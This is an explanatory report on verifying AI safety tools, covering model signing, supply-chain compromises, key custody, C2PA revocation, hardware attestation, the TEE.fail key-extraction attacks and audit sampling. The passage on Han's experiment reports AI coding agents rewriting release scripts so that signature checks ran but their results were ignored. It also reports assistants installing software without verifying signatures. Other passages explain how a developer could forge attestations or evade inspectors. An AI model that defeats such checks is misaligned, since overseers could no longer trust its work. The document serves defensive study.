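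Time-stamping lets a signature remain valid after the signing certificate expires. An independent time-stamp authority signs a statement that the signature existed at a particular moment, which shows that the certificate was still valid then. If a key is stolen, time-stamps also help to separate signatures made before the theft from later ones, because a thief can set back the clock on his own computer but can't get an honest authority to backdate a time-stamp.

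### Signing a model with OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes the model-signing library that Maruseac and colleagues announced. It works with Sigstore, a free public signing service that shortens a key's life to minutes and ties each signature to a verified identity. Suppose a team wants to publish a safety classifier that consists of a folder of twelve files:

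1. The library hashes all twelve files and lists the hashes.
2. It creates a new key pair for this signature alone.
3. The signer logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and the provider confirms who she is. An automated release process can use an identity of its own.
4. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes.
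5. The library signs the list of hashes, Sigstore enters the signature in a public transparency log, and the library discards the signing key.
6. The team publishes the model with a small signature file and tells users which identity to expect.
7. A user gives the library the model, the signature file and the expected identity. The library hashes her copy and checks that the hashes, signature, certificate and log entry all agree.

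The user must specify the expected signer's identity in the last step. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own account, so an attacker can alter a model and validly sign it under their own name. A user who checks only that the signature is valid will accept the altered model.

Google recommends Sigstore as the default because most developers don't want to look after keys or replace them after a theft. Teams that can't use an online service, or don't want a public record of what they sign, can use their own key pair or certificate instead. The library hashes the files the same way whichever method they choose.

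Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker can instead target the account or automated process that signs. Anyone who takes it over can sign as the team. The extra signature would appear in the log, but someone would have to check the log to notice it. Google also assumes that nobody has tampered with the system that trains the model. If somebody altered the weights before the team signed them, the altered version would still have a valid signature.

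### The theft of Trivy's release credentials

In March 2026 attackers took control of the release process of Trivy, an open-source scanner that many developers run automatically to find security flaws in their software. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

In late February the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and took a token with broad permissions. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. According to the advisory that Docker reproduces, the team also did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time.

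On 19 March the attackers used a compromised service account to start Trivy's release automation, which published a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also altered the GitHub component that other projects use to run Trivy, redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code. The altered component stole passwords and keys before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

The team identified and contained the attack in about three hours. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours for the program and about 12 for the GitHub component. Three days later the attackers returned and published two more malicious versions on another site.

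Trivy has published a Sigstore signature with every release file since version 0.68.1. If the automation signed version 0.69.4 in the usual way, checking the signature would not have protected anyone, because the file came from Trivy's release process and so its signature was valid.

Signatures could have exposed the altered version labels. GitHub had signed the original changes to the code, but the attackers' replacements were unsigned, although they carried the original authors' names and dates. Projects that relied on the labels to select the code still ran the replacements. Aqua Security now advises them to identify the code by its full hash, which an attacker cannot point to different code.

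Aqua Security says it has no indication that the attack affected its commercial scanner. That product has separate passwords and signing systems, and it adopts changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. The company has an interest in saying so, but a separate signing system is a sensible precaution regardless.

The theft also spread to other projects. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, traces malicious releases of two packages to a token exposed through Trivy. One of them was LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their software to AI models from different companies. The malicious releases also stole credentials.

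A similar theft affected a tool built specifically for AI safety two months later. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) gives the maintainers' account. On 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a framework for adding checks to AI applications. Security researchers noticed it within about two hours, and PyPI blocked the package. Gurucul, a security company, cites the maintainers' advisory in reporting that the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub token, used it to start automated processes, and so obtained the secrets needed to publish.

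In both thefts, an attacker with access to the automation could publish a release without anyone else's approval. Requiring a second person to approve each release, using a separate account, might have stopped them.

### Who should hold the key

The developer can hold a signing key alone, give it to an outside custodian, or share it among several holders.

| Arrangement | Speed | Liability for a bad signature | Who can change the rules unseen |
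|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Seconds | Clearly the developer's | The developer, or one employee with access |
| Outside custodian | Hours or days | Divided by contract | The custodian, or the developer if the custodian signs whatever it receives |
| Threshold signing, three of five | As long as it takes three holders to respond | Hard to assign without a written agreement | Any three holders acting together |

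Sole custody suits signatures that the developer needs often or urgently, such as those on the permission gate's decisions. But it also lets the developer switch to laxer rules as soon as an auditor has left.

An outside custodian can prevent that only if it reviews what it signs. If it only confirms that a request came from the developer, it protects users from thieves but not from the developer. If it reviews each rule change, it may share the blame for what it misses and will probably want to charge for that risk. It could also forge signatures, and if it goes out of business, the developer may be unable to issue an urgent fix.

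With threshold signing, several people sign together without any of them ever holding the whole key. In the earlier RSA example, the signing key 7 turned the hash 4 into the signature 16. Suppose three people hold the numbers 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. Each raises 4 to the power of her own number, divides by 33 and announces the remainder. The three remainders are 16, 25 and 4. Their product is 1,600, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, the same signature as before.

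This version needs all three people. Hiding the key in a curve lets any three of five people sign. For example, the curve 7 + x + x² has the values 9, 13, 19, 27 and 37 at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each holder gets one of these points. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore its value at x = 0, which is the key, 7. Two points are not enough, because many curves of this kind pass through them. Real schemes use arithmetic with remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. They also let three holders combine partial signatures without reconstructing the key.

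In a simpler arrangement, each of the five holders has her own ordinary key, and users' software accepts a release only if at least three of them have signed it. The signatures show who approved the release, which helps settle liability, but all the software that checks releases has to support the three-signature rule.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each holder's key or share, and each theft is independent of the others. With a three-of-five arrangement, the chance that he gets at least three is

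10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

There are ten ways to choose three holders from five and five ways to choose four. The forger therefore succeeds about 0.12% of the time, compared with 5% for a single key.

The arrangement also makes it easier to sign when people are away. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that at least three are available is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

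Signing works 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single holder. Other arrangements strike a different balance:

| Holders needed | Forger succeeds | Signing works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

In practice, the holders' risks are rarely independent. If all five use the same signing software, one flaw in it could expose every share. Suppose such a flaw accounts for one percentage point of each holder's 5% risk. Each share is as safe as before, but the forger's chance of getting enough shares rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, because the flaw would expose all five together.

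A shared employer causes the same problem. If two holders work in one office and a break-in there would expose both shares, the forger's chance is 0.73%, the same as when any two of three shares are enough to sign. If three of the five holders work for the developer, it can sign whatever it likes without the two outsiders. A group meant to restrain the developer should therefore include at most two of its employees, and the other members shouldn't depend on it for their income.

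The holders also need to understand what they are signing. They cannot tell from a hash whether a new rule is laxer than the old one, so they should see the two versions side by side and calculate the hash themselves.

Shared custody doesn't restrain a developer that controls which keys the checking software accepts. In the permission-gate example, five people might share the key that certifies the gate's signing key. But if the company's engineers can install a different trust anchor in the payment system, they can bypass all five. Sharing the key works much better if the company's bank controls the trust anchor.

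The three-of-five rule for the gate's certifying key could also cover changes to the gate's rules. One or two holders might be enough to revoke a key, since a thief can use a stolen key until it is revoked. A hostile or careless holder could then shut the tool down, but a needless shutdown is usually easier to repair than a forged approval.

### The Nikon Z6III and C2PA's rules on revocation

Guarding a key carefully does not help if the device that holds it signs something it shouldn't. In August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for its Z6III camera that let it sign its photographs. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Without stealing the key, he could obtain valid signatures on images the camera had not taken, including an AI-generated picture of a pug flying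 a plane.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, but neither step fully solved the problem. A camera lost its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing. The available checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his false images failed it. Nikon could not change the default because other people maintained the tools.

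Honest photographers were affected too, because Nikon told them they could no longer use the signatures on their existing pictures as proof of origin. heise online's *Photo news* describes the actual damage as probably small, because few people used such signatures yet.

The camera followed the standard of C2PA, a coalition of more than 300 organisations and individuals that specifies how to attach signed records of origin to media files. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved certificate authorities (C2PA, 2025). To join the list, an authority must sign a legal agreement and show that it meets C2PA's security requirements. It can then issue certificates to makers of cameras and software, and each certificate records the product's security level. C2PA keeps a similar list of time-stamp authorities.

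Like any signature, a C2PA record does not show that the content it covers is true. The trust list is only as reliable as the products that get certificates through it.

The standard recommends that signing software check with the certificate authority whether the certificate is still valid and store the result in the file. It doesn't require this, because the check needs an internet connection, which cameras often lack. Someone can add the result to the file later.

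C2PA's security guidance for version 2.0 of the standard says that people can still validate a record after its certificate has expired or been revoked. Revocation can also apply only to signatures from certain periods, which the checker identifies by their time-stamps. This makes sense for an archive, because if a thief steals a newspaper's key in June, readers can still trust the pictures the newspaper signed and time-stamped in May.

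These rules fit the Nikon case less well, because the service had the flaw from the day it began. A false picture could contain a truthful statement that its certificate was valid at the time of signing. To reject that picture, the checker has to look up the certificate's current status, and the revocation has to cover the day of signing.

If a checking tool asks the certificate authority every time whether a certificate has been revoked, the authority may learn which pictures people are checking, and the check fails if the authority's server is down. A tool that accepts the picture when the check fails gives an attacker a reason to block the connection, while a tool that rejects it will reject genuine pictures whenever the server is down. As a compromise, checking tools can download a signed list of revoked certificates every day. This protects users' privacy but gives a forger up to a day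 to use a revoked certificate before the tools download the updated list.

heise online suggests that nobody had considered an error like Nikon's. But C2PA's guidance already listed the misuse of signing software as a threat, and it described an attacker who feeds a camera false data between the lens and the processor. What was missing was a test that caught this particular flaw before release. heise online proposes that C2PA members check one another's new firmware for such gaps, even if this delays new products.

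### Signatures that go unchecked

Unlike tools that try to verify a signature, other software may install a program without looking for one. Shan (2026) tested this in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, using assistants that write code and install software for their users.

Shan took six real research-software projects and made nine versions of each. Some had a valid signature or a signed statement about how the software was built. In others, the signature or statement came from the wrong issuer, as it might after a forgery. One version was unchanged. Shan then told three AI models to install copies, in 1,920 trials total, and judged the results from records of the files opened and commands run, rather than from the models' own accounts.

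Assistants opened a signature or other evidence of origin in only nine trials (0.5%) before deciding whether to install. None of the 2,114 trials, a total that includes a smaller set with three more models, contained a command to verify anything. The assistants therefore had no way to tell a valid signature from one by the wrong issuer.

Paying for a more capable model did not help. All nine positive trials came from Claude Sonnet 5, which cost about 10 cents a trial. Claude Fable 5, the most capable model in the study, cost about a dollar a trial and opened nothing in 50 trials. That sample is small, so Fable 5's true rate could be as high as 7%.

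Asking for permission did not help either. In half of the main trials the assistant had to request approval before each command, but a script approved every request, so the study can't show whether a person would have refused. It also had no human comparison group, and many programmers probably install software without checking signatures too. They often have no signature to check. In an earlier sample of 30 research projects, Shan found only two that published signed releases.

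AI agents also edit the files that control how projects build and release software, so they could remove a signature check as well as skip one. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) looked for such removals in public code changes by five AI coding agents. Of 711,923 changed files, 9,659 concerned automated builds or releases, and only 23 of those mentioned a program that verifies signatures. None of the 23 changes removed a check or made it optional, and seven added one.

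That is mildly reassuring, but the 23 changes came from only 19 submissions. If agents weakened the check in one submission out of ten, a sample of 19 would still have a 14% chance of containing no case. The sample also ends in 2025 and contains few private release systems, where signatures matter most. It shows more clearly that agents rarely work on signature checks at all.

A search for missing checks can also overlook a check that runs but has no effect. In a separate experiment, Han gave agents pretexts for changing a release script. Twenty of the resulting scripts still ran the verification command but ignored its result, so they let through a file with a bad signature. Han had chosen pretexts that were known to work, so the count is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. A team can guard against this by regularly running its release process on a wrongly signed file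 and confirming that the process stops.

Shan concludes that verification has to be built into the program that runs the assistant, because neither the models nor the approval step provided it. The same reasoning applies to human users. A safety tool's updater can refuse any release without a valid signature from the expected identity. The updater cannot protect the first download, so the package installer or the assistant's software needs to have the expected identity in advance, from a source that an attacker who has taken over the project's web page cannot change.

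## Showing that the published code is the code that runs

A signature lets users check a safety tool they download, but not software on the developer's servers, because they never receive the file. Even if the developer publishes the code, users need other evidence that the servers run it.

xAI published the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, without showing that they were the ones Grok was running. On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Two days later, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt (The Decoder, 2025). In its statement, quoted in Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's "White Genocide" Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give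 a specific response on a political topic. It promised to begin "publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub", where the public could review every change, and then published the prompts there.

Outsiders can now read and criticise those instructions, which is useful, but they can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. If an employee changed the prompt on the servers again without updating GitHub, the public copy would not show it. Users noticed the change in May because the answers were bizarre, and a subtler one might have gone unnoticed for months. xAI also promised safeguards to stop employees changing the prompt without review, but outsiders have to take its word that these work.

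Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that even if a cloud AI service used only open-source software, a user's device would have no widely available way to confirm that the service was running an unmodified version. Apple built its own system to make this possible for one service.

### From source code to a running server

Suppose a company publishes a safety classifier and claims that its chat service uses it to check every message. To show that a particular server runs this classifier, the company needs a chain of evidence with six links.

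| Link | What it adds | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | People can read what the program does | Reviewers have to work from machine instructions |
| Reproducible build | Anyone can confirm that the source produces the file the server uses | The company can add hidden code when it builds the file |
| Fingerprint | A hash identifies the exact build | Two builds can share a name and version number but behave differently |
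| Log entry | Everyone can see which builds the company has approved | The company can make a special build for one user, and nobody else will find out |
| Attestation | The hardware signs the fingerprint of the software it started | The company can log one build and run another |
| Client that refuses unlisted builds | The user's software checks the server before sending anything | A mismatch has no consequences, or someone finds it too late |

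Servers run a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source code. Two people who compile the same source often get different binaries, because the tools may record the time or folder names on each computer. The hashes then differ too, and it's hard to tell whether the cause is a harmless date or hidden code. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes the version of every tool and removes such details, so everyone gets identical binaries. Reproducible builds don't catch a compromised compiler, which could add the same hidden code to every copy.

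Nobody can check a large model's weights by repeating its training, because that would cost too much and would probably give slightly different numbers. The company can publish the hash of the weights, and people who have the weights can test them, but they can't confirm which data or training methods produced the weights.

In attestation, the server's hardware hashes each piece of software before starting it and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The chip's manufacturer has signed a certificate for that key, so users must trust the manufacturer. The user's software also sends a random number for the chip to include in what it signs, which prevents the company from replaying an old attestation.

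A dishonest server could still pass the random number to an honest machine and send back that machine's attestation. To guard against this, the attestation should include a public encryption key whose matching private key never leaves the attested machine. The user's software encrypts its message with the public key, so a server that relays another machine's attestation can't read the message.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects the result. The security company Trail of Bits says in *PCC* (2024) that since 2021 it has published attacks on machine-learning software at runtime, including one that swaps a model's weights as the model loads. So a server could start the right program and then load the wrong classifier. The company in the example should include the weights, the policy text and the blocking threshold in what the hardware measures. For Grok, the fingerprint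 would need to include the system prompt.

Even a complete chain shows only what one machine runs. The company could keep a second group of servers with no classifier and send some customers there. This matters little for privacy, because a user who wants her data protected will choose software that refuses to connect to unlisted servers. But a user who wants help with a crime would willingly connect to a server with no classifier, so this safeguard does not protect third parties. A regulator who wants to know that every message passes through the classifier also needs a reliable count of the company's servers, or some other way to find those without one.

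### How a log proves what it contains

The operator of a transparency log arranges the entries' hashes in a tree so that users don't have to download the whole log. Suppose the log has eight entries with hashes h1 to h8. The operator joins h1 and h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, does the same with the other pairs, and then combines the results in the same way until one hash remains. The operator signs this final hash, which is called the root.

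To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the user three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The user hashes the entry herself to get h3. She combines h3 with h4 to get h34, then h12 with h34 to get h1234, and finally h1234 with h5678. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with about a million entries needs 20 hashes.

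A similar calculation shows that the operator has not removed or altered anything. Suppose an observer saved the root when the log had six entries and the root combined h1234 with h56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She combines the first two and compares the result with the root she saved. Then she combines h56 with h78, combines h1234 with the result, and compares this with the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged.

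Even with these proofs, the operator could keep two logs, showing one user a log that lists a build made to spy on her and everyone else a log without that build. Both logs would pass every check described above, so the user and the researchers would discover the difference only by comparing roots.

Independent observers, often called witnesses, can make that comparison routine. Each witness keeps the latest root it has seen and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old one. Suppose users' software accepts a root only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do. If two signatures were enough, the operator could show each log to a different pair of witnesses, and all four could sign in good faith.

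Requiring signatures from four of the five witnesses would protect users even if two were dishonest, because at least three witnesses would have to sign both conflicting logs. But if two witnesses were offline, users could not accept any new root. The witnesses should also be in different countries if users worry that a government might pressure the witnesses.

Apple forbids operators in its programme for public logs of website certificates from presenting conflicting views of a log to different parties. Somebody still has to compare the views to enforce this rule. A log of software contains only fingerprints, so people also need to obtain and examine the software itself.

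### What Apple publishes and which keys it keeps

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or a Mac. Apple designed it to keep those requests private, even from its own staff, rather than to enforce rules on what the models may say. It is still a useful example for safety tools because it includes nearly every step needed to show that the published code is the code that runs.

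Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists four projects whose source code the company has released:

- CloudAttestation creates and checks the servers' attestations.
- Thimble includes the program on the user's device that refuses unlisted software.
- splunkloggingd filters the logs that can leave a server.
- srd_tools contains the tools for running PCC software on a researcher's own Mac.

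Apple provides this code under a limited-use licence that lets researchers analyse it. An ordinary open-source licence would also let other companies build on it.

Apple promised to publish the rest mainly as binaries for every production version of the software, including the operating system, the applications, the program that starts the machine and the firmware of the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. A researcher with a suitable Mac can start one of these versions in a simulated server, modify it and run demonstration models on it.

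Apple releases only part of the source, so outsiders can't rebuild most of the binaries to check that they match their source. They can check that the published binaries match the log, and users' devices can check that the servers match it too. But to review most of the binaries, outsiders have to read machine instructions, which takes longer and makes faults easier to miss.

Outsiders may also have to wait to examine the code. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it makes the relevant software updates available. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for up to three months before any outsider could examine it. The version would remain in the log, and the risk of later exposure is a deterrent, but it doesn't protect people whose requests the servers have already processed.

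Apple keeps the keys used to authenticate PCC software and servers. A PCC server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Each server also needs a certificate for its own keys, and a user's device sends nothing to a server whose certificate it cannot validate. Each server's Secure Enclave protects the separate keys that decrypt users' requests, and Apple says nobody can copy or extract them.

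It would be risky for Apple to sign a spying version of the software, because devices would accept it only if it appeared in the log. Apple could cheat with less risk by making a key outside any Secure Enclave, certifying it as a genuine server's key and using it to sign false attestations. The log would show nothing unusual, because the attestations would identify the software as an approved version.

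Apple guards against this with a supervised process for adding servers. Staff take high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and activating a switch that detects tampering. They check the server again when it arrives at the data centre. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the work. An independent auditor examines these controls, and Apple publishes a report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. Apple commissions the audit, and the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves.

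So users rely partly on cryptography and partly on the people who watch Apple's staff prepare the servers to protect them against a dishonest Apple. Apple also writes the software on the user's device that makes the checks. Researchers can inspect that software, but most users can't replace it with someone else's version.

Attestation can also fail to reveal that a server has been tampered with. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for finding a flaw of this kind. He exploited an error in a check that the server makes when it starts, which let him write files with the highest level of access and divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine. Research servers gave the same attestation result whether or not he had tampered with them.

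Apple fixed the problem in release 5E290.3, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public list of software flaws. Until then, an attestation could correctly identify the release without revealing what an attacker had added. Apple had anticipated this kind of failure and offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can make a server run code that its attestation does not cover.

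In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Google's servers, using NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company will keep complete control over the software and that its devices will accept only versions it has approved. Apple also maintains an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system.

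For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the software attestation depends on trust anchors from at least two independent suppliers, so one stolen key is not enough to defeat it. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple planned to add these protections gradually during testing.

### NVIDIA's open agent and private verdict

Apple publishes little source code but lets users' devices make the final check. NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, does roughly the reverse. Its customers install a program, called an agent, that collects information about the NVIDIA processors in their servers. The agent is open source under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence agent*. Customers can read the code or save a sample of the output to see what the agent sends to NVIDIA.

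NVIDIA controls the rest of the check. As NVIDIA describes it, the agent requests measurements from the graphics processor, which signs them with a certificate that depends on NVIDIA's trust anchor. The agent sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA created when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats the check daily or whenever the customer asks, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors.

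Independent software may not remove this dependence. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch* announced an open-source program that collects evidence from NVIDIA's chips and sends it to NVIDIA's service for verification.

Passing the check shows that a processor is genuine and configured as NVIDIA expects. It does not identify the AI model on the processor or show whether a safety classifier checks the model's output. The service is also optional, so an operator could install the agent on 900 machines and leave it off another 100. NVIDIA built the service to help operators find faults and manage their equipment, and these limits don't matter much for that purpose.

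How much a customer, a government or a rival state can verify depends largely on whether it trusts the company at the end of the chain.

| Who is checking | Apple's PCC | NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her device checks the server's software automatically, but she relies on Apple to certify only real servers | Can check what the agent sends, but relies on NVIDIA for the verdict |
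| Government with authority over the company | Could also inspect the servers, question staff and demand the full source code | Could also inspect the service and the reference values |
| Rival state | Can study the published software, but can't check that the servers are genuine | Can read the agent's code, but has to accept a foreign company's verdict |

The customer's position is reasonable if she mainly fears criminals or careless employees. Apple and NVIDIA have reputations to protect, and neither gains much by deceiving an ordinary customer.

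A government can use legal powers to fill some of the gaps, but those powers also make the evidence less convincing abroad. Suppose the United States and China agreed that large AI services must run certain safety classifiers. American officials could inspect an American chipmaker's service, but Chinese officials might suspect that the US government had ordered the company to sign false attestations and keep the order secret. Publishing the agent's source code would not remove that suspicion, because the false statement would come from the company, which holds the signing key.

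American officials would face the reverse problem if they wanted to check a Chinese data centre that used American chips. They might trust the chipmaker, but the people they were checking would have physical possession of the chips.

### What TEE.fail and WireTap did to attestation

Attestation is reliable only if the key inside the chip stays secret. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from recent Intel processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000 and that hobbyists could assemble it from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

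The researchers attacked fully updated machines that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With an extracted key, they could sign false attestations for software that ran without hardware protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let an AI workload pass NVIDIA's check while running unprotected. A user would have seen a valid attestation and had no reason to suspect anything.

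TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack the same researchers had published weeks earlier. According to Intel (2025), WireTap and a similar attack called Battering RAM affected its third-generation Xeon server processors, which use an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6. It also extracted secret keys from software in protected areas of AMD's recent processors, despite a feature AMD had added to prevent earlier attacks.

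Intel replied that its technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about its own protection and adds that AMD plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for some time.

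The companies had already excluded physical attacks in their technical documents, and that makes sense for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company. Guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machine, and the hardware protects her from other customers' software and from remote administrators.

Many services use the technology for a purpose it does not suit. Some cryptocurrency networks accept a server from anyone, anywhere, if it presents a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues found that a dishonest operator on one such network, BuilderNet, could read the network's secrets and profit from them undetected. On another network, Secret, all the servers that validated transactions shared a master key, so breaking into one server exposed the whole network's private data.

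A safety tool's designer can avoid the second mistake by giving each server different keys. Apple does something similar in PCC, where a device encrypts each request for only a few servers. An attacker who broke into one server could read only a small share of the requests, though a stolen attestation key might also let the attacker impersonate genuine machines.

### When the party being checked owns the hardware

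An AI developer that has to prove which software it runs is in much the same position as a dishonest operator on a cryptocurrency network. It owns or controls the servers, can tamper with them in private for as long as it likes, and may gain a great deal from a false attestation. The usual advice to choose a trustworthy data centre doesn't help, because the developer itself owns or controls the data centre.

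A large AI company or a government could easily have afforded the older $170,000 equipment, so TEE.fail's low price matters less for them than for hobbyists. The more important finding for them is that the owner of a fully updated machine can extract its attestation key and then use that key on other machines.

This makes occasional inspections much weaker. Suppose a developer has tampered with 20 of its 1,000 servers and lets an inspector examine 50 chosen at random. She has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 20. But the developer may need to extract a key from only one server to forge attestations for many. If that server still shows signs of tampering, she has a 5% chance of picking it and would have to examine 950 servers to raise that to 95%. If the developer has removed the equipment it used and left no trace, she will find nothing.

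Chuang and colleagues describe two countermeasures that operators of such networks have begun to adopt. Operators can confirm that a server is in a known, secure data centre, or they can accept attestations only from specific processors that users know are in safe places, much as Apple's ledger lists the machines Google uses for PCC. Both measures make it harder for a stranger to use a stolen key, but they aren't enough against a developer that owns the approved building and processors.

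An inspector therefore needs physical evidence from the whole period between visits. She could put numbered seals on the server cases, point cameras at them, and store the recordings somewhere the developer does not control. A tamper switch could erase the server's attestation key if somebody opens the case. She has to apply the seals before the developer can extract the key, ideally at the factory, and on each visit she has to know that the server in front of her is the one she sealed.

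These measures also slow repairs. In a data centre with thousands of servers, parts fail regularly, and technicians would need a witness each time they opened a case. The developer could keep spare sealed servers and let the inspector attend repairs once a week, though some equipment would sit idle.

Seals don't help if the inspector distrusts the chip's manufacturer. Two rival states could instead agree on a small attesting device, publish its complete design and have a batch of, say, 100 made. Each side would pick 20 devices at random to take apart and compare with the design. If the manufacturer had altered ten of the 100, the chance that neither side would find an altered device would be less than 1%. If it had altered only one, the chance of missing it would be 60%, but if the two sides also assigned the devices at random, the manufacturer couldn't know where the altered one would end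 up.

Representatives of both sides would watch each remaining device generate its own signing key and would record the public key. Neither side could then forge an attestation, and neither would need to rely on the other's certificate authority. Alternatively, each side could build its own device, and a checker could require signatures from both. PCC on Google's servers already combines trust anchors from different suppliers, but those suppliers are all American, which would not reassure a rival of the United States.

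A small device is easier to inspect than an AI processor with tens of billions of transistors, but it gets less information about what the processor is doing. It could hash the software and weights as the server loads them, but a compromised processor might then run something else. To detect this, the device could record a random sample of the server's inputs and outputs. Inspectors could later run those inputs through the approved software on hardware they trust and check whether the outputs match.

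The developer would reasonably worry that someone could use a device with this access to steal its model or its customers' messages. The design should therefore keep the recorded samples on the premises and let the device send out only short hashes. Both sides would have to check that restriction as carefully as they check the signing, because a rival could use any spare capacity in the device's messages to leak secrets a little at a time.

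## What outside auditors can establish, and with what access

An attestation identifies the software on one machine. An auditor usually has wider questions, such as whether a company's payment gate approved any forbidden payments last year, or whether staff switch off a filter when it slows them down. How much she can find out depends on what the company lets her see, and no kind of access would let her detect every deception.

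| Access | What she can establish | Deception she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public code only | How the tool behaves when someone runs it as published | The developer runs different code, or none |
| Signed records | The developer's key signed these decisions, and nobody has altered them since | The developer signed false records or left some out |
| Attested systems | These machines started this software | The developer sends some of the work to other machines |
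| Queries on private data | An agreed calculation gave this answer on the data supplied | The developer removed awkward data first |
| Work on the developer's premises | What internal records show and how staff explain them | The developer kept the worst material outside the agreed scope |

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an auditor who spends a week in the office may learn how staff respond to alerts but still not know which build the servers run, because her only evidence of the build is a screen that the staff control.

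### Sampling a million signed decisions

Suppose the permission gate in the earlier example signed 1,000,000 decisions last year. Checking some of its rules takes human judgement, such as deciding whether an invoice looks genuine, so the auditor has to read the records herself. She picks 300 at random, checks their signatures and finds no violations.

If 1% of all the decisions were violations, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

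0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A violation rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In a million, that still allows up to about 10,000 violations.

If a sample contains no violations, dividing 3 by the number of records in it gives roughly the same limit. A clean sample of 3,000 records would lower the limit to 0.1%, or 1,000 violations in the million. If there were only ten violations in the million, she would have to read about 259,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

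She can do better by sampling the decisions that matter most. If 20,000 of them concern payments above 10,000 euros, and she checks 300 of those and finds no violations, she can conclude that the whole group contains at most about 200. If a rule needs no judgement and the company has kept all million requests, she can rerun them all through the gate's engine instead of sampling.

If the company knew in advance which 300 records the auditor would read, it could correct only those. She should therefore obtain a hash of the whole set before drawing her random numbers.

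### False and missing records

These calculations assume that the million records are true and complete. The signatures don't prove either, because the company holds the gate's signing key. The company can sign a record saying a payment was refused when it went through, or keep no record of the payment at all.

Numbering records makes missing ones easier to notice. If the gate numbers its decisions and the auditor finds 41,306 followed by 41,308, she can ask what happened to 41,307. But a company that can sign new records can also renumber the old ones. The hardware that holds the signing key can prevent this by numbering each record itself, using a counter that only goes up.

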